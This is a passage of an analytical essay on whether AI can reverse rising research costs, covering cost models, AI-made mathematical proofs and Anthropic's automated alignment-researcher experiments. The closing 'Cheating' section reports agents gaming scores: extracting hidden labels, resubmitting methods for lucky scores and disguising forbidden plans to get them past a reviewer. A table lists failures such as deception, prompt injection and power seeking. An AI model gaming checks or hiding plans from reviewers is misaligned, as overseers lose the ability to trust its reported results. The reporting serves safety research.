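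Avestimehr and colleagues suggest an α of 2 for elementary mathematics, 1.5 for competition mathematics and 1.05 for open problems, but these are placeholders rather than measurements. To estimate α for a safety problem, researchers would have to record how often an AI returns to findings it has already made.

The models predict very different gains from cheaper research. If AI makes research ten times cheaper, the same budget yields one more finding under the base-10 logarithmic law. Under NOVA with α = 1.5, it yields 4.6 times as many discoveries, because 10^(1/1.5) is about 4.6. A field with 20 findings would therefore have 21 under the logarithmic law and about 93 under NOVA. The table's column for the idea production function assumes that the savings pay for more researchers over the same period.

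| Research becomes cheaper by a factor of | Logarithmic law, base 10 | Idea production function, λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 | NOVA, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 more finding | 2.1 times the technology level | 4.6 times the discoveries |
| 100 | 2 more findings | 4.2 times the technology level | 22 times the discoveries |
| 1,000 | 3 more findings | 8.7 times the technology level | 100 times the discoveries |

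Much of this gap arises because NOVA counts every valid result as one discovery, however minor, while Rescher counts only major findings. If the importance of a body of results is the logarithm of its size, as Rescher assumes, then 4.6 times as many results amount to only two-thirds of a major finding. Both models could therefore be right about the same field, since an AI might produce many minor safety results while important ones stayed expensive.

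Returns are also logarithmic when only the best proposal matters. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves that the expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with the number of proposals, unless outstanding ones are unusually common. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 proposals is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. A distribution with more outstanding proposals helps only if someone can recognise them.

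NOVA's cost law leaves out the cost of checking. If generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $99, making generation ten times cheaper saves only 90 cents in every $100, so the same budget yields about 1 per cent more discoveries. Problems that can be scored automatically largely avoid this limit, but for those that need expert review, the 4.6-fold gain requires checking to become ten times cheaper too.

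Training on accepted results can also narrow the AI's search. Suppose each round of training favours an accepted finding over an undiscovered one by 10 per cent. After 50 rounds, the undiscovered finding's likelihood relative to the accepted one has fallen to less than 1 per cent of its starting value, and the AI may never generate it. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that this can't happen if each update also pulls the AI back towards a fixed starting distribution. But this protects only ideas that the AI had some chance of generating at the start. If a new kind of hazard is absent from everything the AI has learned, the AI could fail to find it however many candidates it generates.

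### When false findings outnumber genuine ones

The cost law also assumes that a steady share of the AI's output is valid and that the checker accepts a steady share of the valid candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues show what goes wrong as new findings become scarce. Let M be the share of candidates that are both new and valid, and U the share that are invalid. The checker accepts a fraction p of the new valid candidates and wrongly accepts a fraction δ (delta) of the invalid ones. When repeats within a batch are rare,

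false results accepted per genuine new one ≈ (δ × U) / (p × M)

Suppose a checker accepts every valid candidate and 1 per cent of invalid ones, and every candidate is either new and valid or invalid. If 10 per cent of 10,000 candidates are new and valid, the checker accepts 1,000 genuine findings and 90 false ones, or about 11 genuine findings for each false one. If only 0.1 per cent are new and valid, the same checker, with the same error rates, accepts 10 genuine findings and about 100 false ones, so false findings outnumber genuine ones by about 10 to 1.

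To get back to 11 to 1, the checker would have to wrongly accept no more than about 1 in 11,000 invalid candidates, down from 1 in 100. It would also have to examine 100 times as many candidates for each genuine finding. If halving the error rate takes twice as much checking per candidate, the amount of checking per genuine finding rises about 11,000-fold. If doubling the checking cuts the error rate to a quarter, the amount still rises about 1,000-fold. Making candidates easier to generate doesn't reduce the checking required.

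The trap is milder when most unsuccessful candidates repeat known findings, because repeats are valid and accepting them does no harm. If 0.1 per cent of candidates are new and valid but only 10 per cent are invalid, the same checker accepts about one false result for each new, valid one. The trap disappears in formal mathematics because a proof checker accepts no invalid proofs.

Safety research is more exposed to false positives, because many of its results depend on experiments or expert judgement. A false positive here is a safeguard that people rely on but that doesn't work. Avestimehr and colleagues also assume that the checker's errors are independent, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out correlated errors. If the same AI both proposes and checks safeguards, it may accept the same mistake every time, and repeated checking won't expose it. The AI then trains on the mistake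 and becomes more likely to propose it again.

### When the target moves

In all these models, the problem stays the same while people work on it. To see how much this matters, suppose that the first generation of AI needs one safety finding, the second needs two new ones, the third three and the fourth four, and that earlier findings keep working. Suppose also that each generation makes safety research ten times cheaper. The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate. The two laws use different units, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

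| Model generation | New findings needed | Logarithmic law: cost at original prices | Logarithmic law: cost after price cuts | NOVA, α = 1.5: cost at original prices | NOVA, α = 1.5: cost after price cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 990 | 99 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 999,000 | 9,990 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 billion | 10 million | 17 | 0.017 |

Given the same savings from better tools and the same growth in the number of findings needed, the cost of making each generation safe falls under the power law but grows about a millionfold over three generations under the logarithmic law. If each generation needed only one new finding, the savings would almost exactly cancel the logarithmic law's rising costs. The danger therefore comes from steeply rising costs combined with a growing list of problems. If old safeguards also stop working on new models, the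 cost is higher under either law.

Faster AI progress would also leave less calendar time for safety research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stays near 1.4 and nothing else holds research back. To complete a year's safety research in a tenth of the time, a field with λ = 3/4 would need about 22 times as many researchers, and even unlimited staff might not be enough. Ho and Whitfill criticise the idea production function for setting no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit as a separate parameter.

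### Does AI help add or multiply?

AI systems could supply much of the extra labour, but the value of their help depends on how it combines with earlier human work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. On the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the AI's research, so its value depends on how well those people understand the subject.

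Suppose people have done 10 units of work and AI will later do 1,000. Doubling the human contribution raises the additive total from 1,010 to 1,020, or 1 per cent, and the multiplicative total from 10,000 to 20,000. On the additive view, people can reasonably leave most safety research to later, cheaper AI, but on the multiplicative view the work they do now is worth far more. Diminishing returns still limit the benefit. If doubling the total doubles effective research effort, it yields only 0.3 of a further finding under the logarithmic law, compared with 1.6 times as many discoveries under NOVA.

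Readers of the essay disagreed about this. One reader finds language models useful only when already close to knowing the answer, because it is then possible to spot wrong ones. Another doubts that human supervision of research will be the bottleneck for long, and would rather work on methods for overseeing powerful AI systems, which would help with everyone's problems. But developing those methods is also human work that makes later AI research more valuable, so this objection is mostly about which human work has that effect.

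In NOVA, experts can guide the AI towards promising areas, improve the checking, and propose findings of their own. The first two multiply the AI's output, and the third adds to it. Suppose an AI generates 100,000 candidates, 0.1 per cent of which are new and valid, and the checker accepts half of those, which gives 50 findings. If an expert's guidance raises the valid share to 0.3 per cent and the expert's review raises the acceptance rate to 75 per cent, the total becomes 225. Ten findings from the expert's own proposals bring it to 235. Poor guidance can multiply the output by less than one, leaving fewer findings than the AI would have made alone.

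Simple multiplication probably overstates what large amounts of AI labour can achieve, because it lets the total grow without limit even if human understanding stays fixed. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the gain as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and how much the other tasks slow the work. Suppose a safety project spends half its time running experiments and half interpreting the results. If AI makes the experiments a hundred times faster but people interpret the results at the old speed, the project still takes just over half as long as before.

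Cunningham and colleagues expect the same pattern in AI development, with larger gains where results are easy to verify and faster growth only until the other work becomes the bottleneck. For safety problems that can be scored automatically, little other work may remain. For problems that need expert judgement, a hundredfold fall in the cost of experiments could roughly halve the cost of the next finding, and further cuts would barely lower it.

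## Where machine learning has made discovery cheaper

Machine learning has cut the cost of findings most where the answer already lies in existing data or where people can easily check it. Reading the scientific literature, predicting the shapes of proteins and proving theorems all fit this description to some degree. Theorem proving is the most important test of cost escalation, because in 2026 it came to include problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. These proofs come closest so far to being low-cost versions of the major findings that Rescher counted.

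### Reading the literature

A systematic review combines the results of every study on one question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Reviewers search databases with broad terms, screen titles and abstracts, read the promising papers in full and copy the numbers they need into a table. Most of the papers they screen are irrelevant. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) points out that even narrow sub-disciplines now produce thousands of articles a year, and that language models can scan, classify and summarise them on a scale no person could match.

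How much time this saves depends on which of the model's errors a reviewer has to catch. If a search returns 10,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, and a person needs 30 seconds for each, screening by hand takes about 83 hours. If a model passes on 400 abstracts that include 97 of the relevant ones, reading those takes a little over three hours. But finding the three relevant studies that the model missed means reading the other 9,600 abstracts, which takes another 80 hours, so the model saves no time. Spot checks don't help much, since a random sample of 500 rejected abstracts would contain none of the three about 85 per cent of the time.

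Mistakes in extracted numbers are easier to catch if the model records where in the paper it found each number. But if copying a number by hand takes five minutes and checking it takes one, using a model makes the work at most five times faster, even if the model is instantaneous. A second model can't fully replace the human check, because it will often repeat the first one's mistakes. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four providers, whose errors in chemistry and physics correlated at above 0.8.

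Some of the errors already reach print. Castellacci and colleagues also cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers, in which the rate of fabricated references rose from one per 2,828 papers in 2023 to one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026. They describe Grafström's model of academic work, in which AI takes over some tasks but creates new ones, such as verification and compliance, and researchers probably end up working more.

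AI has made reviews much cheaper when they can tolerate a few missed studies. This drop in cost doesn't reverse the rising cost of research, because a reversal would require the cost of successive findings to keep falling. The next review takes about as much checking as the last one, and reading more papers can't provide the results of a clinical trial that nobody ran.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to work out these shapes one at a time in the laboratory. Biochemists tried for half a century to predict them from the sequence of amino acids, until researchers at the AI company DeepMind solved the problem with a system called AlphaFold, which earned them a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters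 had deposited in a public database. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes from existing data because a protein's sequence and shape are related in a regular way, and the database held enough examples of both. Experimenters spent decades filling that database, so the price of a prediction leaves out most of what it cost to make. A field without such a collection can't copy AlphaFold's success by buying more computing.

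Predicting another protein structure now takes a little computing time, and the hundred-millionth prediction took no more than the first. The cost of this kind of finding has stopped rising. But very few of the 200 million predictions would count as major discoveries, and biologists have moved on to questions that can't be answered from a single static shape, such as how a protein moves or what a newly designed one will do in a cell. Structure prediction looks like a new instrument in Rescher's sense, one that turned a research problem into routine output. A few years of data aren't enough to tell whether it also lowered the cost of the next major finding in biology.

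### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed what became known as the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns networks of points in which each point is given one of many colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. One can choose a colour for one point, follow the links, and start again with another colour if they lead to a contradiction. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is infeasible to tell a network where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent.

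If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods on many optimisation problems is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method.

Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked for seven years on questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 he began to receive messages about a rumoured AI proof, which he at first thought was a joke. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page preprint that proved a weaker, related statement. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture itself, as one of 372 sets of mathematical results.

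The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step of an argument follows from the steps before it. People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. The certificate let mathematicians know that the conjecture was true before they knew why. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper unreadable without help from an AI. She called its central construction "completely new" and "alien craziness".

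Harder results followed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 and put aside after a few failed attempts to prove it. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

### What a proof costs

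Such a result usually took a specialist years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved that August. In more ordinary work, the time saved is smaller but still large. By April, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians were doing in a day what had once taken them weeks or months.

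Four sets of results give some idea of the new prices. The Erdős problems in the first row are open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Ruiz and colleagues gave them to an AI agent that writes its proofs in Lean. The August results come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Navier–Stokes problem, open for about 90 years, asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can, and the figure for the effort involved comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The number of October attempts comes from The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026),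 and the computing cost from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| Work | Problems tried | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | More than 10 | 10 | About $2,000 for all ten |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | 1 | 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 sets of results | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking" per result |

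Counting failed attempts can raise these figures a great deal. If Tsoukalas and colleagues spent $300 on every problem they tried, each of the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000. OpenAI's August figure is $200 per result, but it covers only the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed for the ten successes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed. Even if nine attempts failed for each success, and every attempt cost $200, a result would cost $2,000, far less than two years of a doctoral student's stipend.

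In October about 9 per cent of the attempts succeeded, counting each set of results as one success. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking rather than three. The figure could be higher, since an unsuccessful search goes on until somebody stops it. The work needed little human labour; *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

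### Falling prices, rising difficulty

For a given model, harder problems still take much more computing. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model that solved Navier–Stokes also solved more than 100 other open problems within weeks. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, Navier–Stokes took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Even if an hour of ChatGPT Pro thinking used a hundred times as much computing as an agent-hour, Navier–Stokes would have taken about 3,000 times as much computing as the average October result. This shows that the computing needed to prove theorems can vary widely within a field at any one time. It doesn't show how much research costs rise for findings of equal importance, because Navier–Stokes is also a more important result.

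The cost of solving a given problem seems to be falling fast from one model to the next. At the start of August, Brown said that OpenAI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The company began training its next model on 28 August and announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, on 8 September. Within six weeks, it could afford to solve a problem that it previously could not solve at any price it was willing to pay. Strong new tools may be arriving before the old ones reach their limits, which would keep lowering the cost of a finding.

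The record is too short to establish a reversal. It covers a few months, comes mostly from one company, and gives costs in dollars, agent-hours and hours of thinking, with no common measure of importance. The move from human to AI proofs did bring an enormous drop in price. To show a reversal, someone would have to run successive models on problems of similar importance and publish the full cost, including failed attempts. A fixed list of open problems would not be quite enough, because the easiest are solved first and the remaining ones are harder on average.

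These prices also exclude the cost of training the model. In Rescher's terms, the model is the instrument, and a field that needs a new one every few months has to pay for it as well as for the hours spent using it. Mathematicians have so far avoided most of that cost because AI companies train models for other customers. Safety researchers may benefit in the same way, at least for work that a general-purpose model does well.

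### Why checking matters so much

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten research-level problems under the name First Proof. Models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to check without experts. Finding the two good proofs meant paying specialists to read all ten, and their time could easily have cost more than the computing.

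A formal proof checker removes most of that expense. It makes a 9 per cent success rate acceptable, because rejecting a bad proof takes only some computing. Without a strict checker, false results from attempts on this scale would outnumber genuine ones. OpenAI released formal proofs for many, but not all, of its October results. Huxiu reports that within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts because of sign errors and repaired another 14.

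Formally checking a proof can also take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page AI solution to an Erdős problem whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Later proofs can reuse that formalisation, so checking could get easier as the library of formalised proofs grows. That makes checking a better candidate for a true reversal than finding proofs.

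The three cases differ in some respects. AlphaFold depended on answers latent in data, and its predictions are not especially easy to verify, since the decisive check is a laboratory experiment. In the Unique Games proof, by contrast, the model drew on earlier papers but the construction that surprised Moshkovitz was new, and the output was usable because it was easy to check. In all three tasks, a failed attempt does little harm and a machine can repeat the work thousands of times. A drug company can't run 4,000 trials on patients if it expects only 9 per cent of them to work.

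Automatic checking also provides only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. The independent group that advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding. If a finding counts only once people can explain it and build on it, much of the work has moved to reading.

### More papers on fewer topics

AI can make findings easier to produce without making a whole science advance faster. The largest study that Castellacci and colleagues cite, by Hao and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists. AI-assisted work tended to move towards areas that already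 had plenty of data.

This fits the idea that AI lowers costs mainly where answers lie in existing data. A 4.63 per cent narrowing of topics is small beside a threefold rise in output, and AI may not account for all of the difference in output, since productive scientists may have adopted it first. Still, if a field tripled its papers while its range of topics shrank slightly, the cost of producing a paper would have fallen, but not the cost of opening a new topic. The cost of opening topics matters more in AI safety, where the worst problems may be ones that nobody has noticed yet.

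The evidence on novelty is mixed. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) estimated the probability that a paper introduces a term that later papers pick up. After adjusting for authors' affiliations and earlier citations, they found a probability of about 5 per cent for papers that used neither AI nor supercomputers, 7 to 8 per cent for papers that used one, and 16 per cent for papers that used both. They warn that this is a correlation, and that better researchers and richer institutions may have taken up these tools earlier. Individual papers could well become more novel while a field narrows, if the new terms cluster in the same data-rich areas.

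### Cheap candidates, expensive experiments

Bianchini and colleagues quote a comparison from Microsoft. Researchers might examine 1,000 candidates with a supercomputer alone, but they could examine 32.5 million in 80 hours if an AI model first screened out all but the best. The number of candidates rises 32,500-fold, but the number of discoveries rises by less because somebody still has to make and test the best candidates. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 compounds a year and one in 50 works. If AI screening raises the hit rate to one in ten, the laboratory gets five successes instead of one. The size of that gain depends on the laboratory's capacity and the quality of the screening, and very little on the number of candidates screened.

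Antibiotics may be the best test of whether a new tool can reopen an area that looked exhausted. Researchers had discovered twenty classes of antibiotics by 1962 and only a handful since, the last arguably in 1987. Chesterman and Loy think that deep-learning models, which can screen millions of molecules, have revived the field, and some of the compounds found with these models work by new mechanisms. That is good evidence that such a revival is possible. But a promising compound is still a long way from an approved drug, and drug companies could already screen huge libraries cheaply while the cost of developing drugs was rising, a trend known as Eroom's law.

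Callaghan (2025), in *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery*, argues that AI is driving the marginal cost of ideas towards zero, so that the main constraint becomes choosing ideas that serve human needs. The argument is theoretical, and it overlooks that most laboratory sciences can test only a few ideas at a time. Bianchini and colleagues list data access, experimentation and human oversight as bottlenecks that more computing won't remove.

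## Experiments on safety problems with a measurable score

For some safety problems, a program can check whether an attempt has worked, which is also what made AI so useful in mathematics. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used such outcome-gradable problems to test automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments by themselves. These tests count failed attempts as well as successes, so they come closer than the historical record to measuring what a safety finding costs.

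An earlier and simpler agent, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what kind of request triggers the behaviour, generates many similar requests along with harmless lookalikes, and trains the faulty model to respond properly to both. It then adjusts the mix of training data and tries again. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, A3 cut the failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) from 68 to 42 per cent, with little change on tests of general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B lost other skills so easily that A3 had to use 85 per cent of the training data to preserve them, and its sycophancy fell by only about 2 per cent. The same fix can evidently be much harder on one model than on another of similar size.

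A3 mostly chooses data and settings for one standard training method. The AARs in Anthropic's two larger experiments could invent methods of their own.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems whose answers they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, including its mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AARs running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong model had 4 billion. The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

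The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

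Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine AARs reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours, and their computing and model access cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

That isn't obviously cheaper than paying people. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour each, the rate Anthropic paid in its later experiment, their week cost $16,800, excluding computing. For about the same money, the agents worked about seven times as many hours and recovered four times as much of the gap. The comparison also favours the agents because they could devise new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting the test.

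Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and this made a large difference. Without it, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Some simple methods scored well. One trained the student first on the labels that the teacher was surest of and then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more complex method reached 0.93 by training sixteen versions of the student, searching the model's internal activity for signs of which answer was correct, and pooling the sixteen predictions. The methods grew more complex early in the experiment, then stayed about as complex while the scores kept rising.

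The researchers then tried the two best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score is still twice the human baseline for chat. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

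In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, one of the leading methods gained only half a percentage point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they read the model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer. Still, the $18,000 bought a finding about two particular small models. If AARs have to repeat the search for every new model, a lasting result costs much more.

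### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from this stand-in problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour that chatbots actually show. For each kind, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read a shared literature survey, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

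Chen and colleagues scored each method by the headroom it closed, which is the share of the gap between a model's starting safety score and a perfect score that the method removes. They calculated this on three to five benchmarks for each failure and took the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the headroom on three benchmarks gets 43 per cent, although the ordinary average is 63. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark gets zero, however well it does on the others.

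The last column of the table shows how long the five agents took to beat the best idea from a group of human researchers, who worked on seven of the ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Headroom closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 44 | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 162 | 82% | 9.7 |
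| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 149 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when a request is disguised | 150 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 169 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 209 | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 125 | 41% | 3.5 |
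| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 177 | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 216 | 26% | 7.4 |

Agents nearly eliminated reward hacking after trying 44 methods, but they removed only about a quarter of the sycophancy after trying 216. Part of the reason is that the sycophancy score is a geometric mean across benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68 per cent of the headroom on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another, but a weak result elsewhere lowered its overall score.

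For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, as well as on the benchmarks they optimised. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

These experiments seem to require several benchmarks for each failure. When Chen and colleagues had a team work against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the headroom. The same method closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks in the suite.

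The repairs had side effects that the headline scores don't reflect. A check on general ability rejected methods that clearly damaged it, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores on a test of following detailed instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues later changed this to "largely preserving", which fits the data better.

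### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea faithfully and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The AARs did better on all seven failures and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

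The researchers, however, never saw a score and could not revise their proposals. This is a severe handicap when one weak benchmark reduces the total to zero, and every human idea scored zero on social bias and reward hacking. An agent whose first attempt scores zero can look for the fault and try again, as a human researcher normally would. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

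On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across runs, against an average of 20 per cent for six human proposals. This compares the best of more than 150 methods in each run with the average human idea. The agents' best method was about a fifth better than the best human proposal. Even that slightly overstates the difference, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If repeated tests of equally good methods varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 150 scores would be about 5 points too high.

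An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working 6.4 hours each would cost about $128 in fees, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea. But the $4 excludes graphics processors, which the $22 figure from April included. It also excludes the work of the researchers who chose the benchmarks, inspected examples from each one by hand and built the agents' working environment. Much of the human work has moved from finding methods to building and checking tests.

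Starting from human ideas made little difference. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began from a researcher's proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. In another set of runs on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea widened the search at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This is hard to reconcile with the April experiment, where different starting directions helped a great deal. One possible explanation is that the August agents began by surveying a large literature, which already contained most of what the researchers would have suggested.

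### Repairing larger models

In two further experiments, twelve AARs spent a week repairing a broader set of ten failures at once, first on a model with 32 billion parameters and then on one with 72 billion. Chen and colleagues scored the results with Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. Fixing one failure usually didn't make another much worse, and on the larger model, 141 of 227 submissions improved all ten. That is encouraging for costs, because if every repair broke an earlier one, researchers would have to keep spending money on the same problems.

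In the trial closest to real use, Chen and colleagues reversed the usual roles by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some safety training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's production process. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

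The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio doesn't show that a safe model has become cheaper to produce, because the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the two scores, and the audit covered ten failures, while production training has many other aims. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks. Still, the April method had failed to produce a clear gain on a production model, and four months later a different agent, working on a different problem, came within seven points of the released model.

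### Cheating

Agents that work for a score sometimes raise it without solving the problem. In April, one AAR noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. They also extracted hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and each time they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

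In August, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data made to resemble the benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was reported as a winner.

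The true rate of cheating could be higher. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating, but the agents were also Opus 4.8, and the check relied partly on their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Checking a more deceptive agent's work could cost much more than the work itself.

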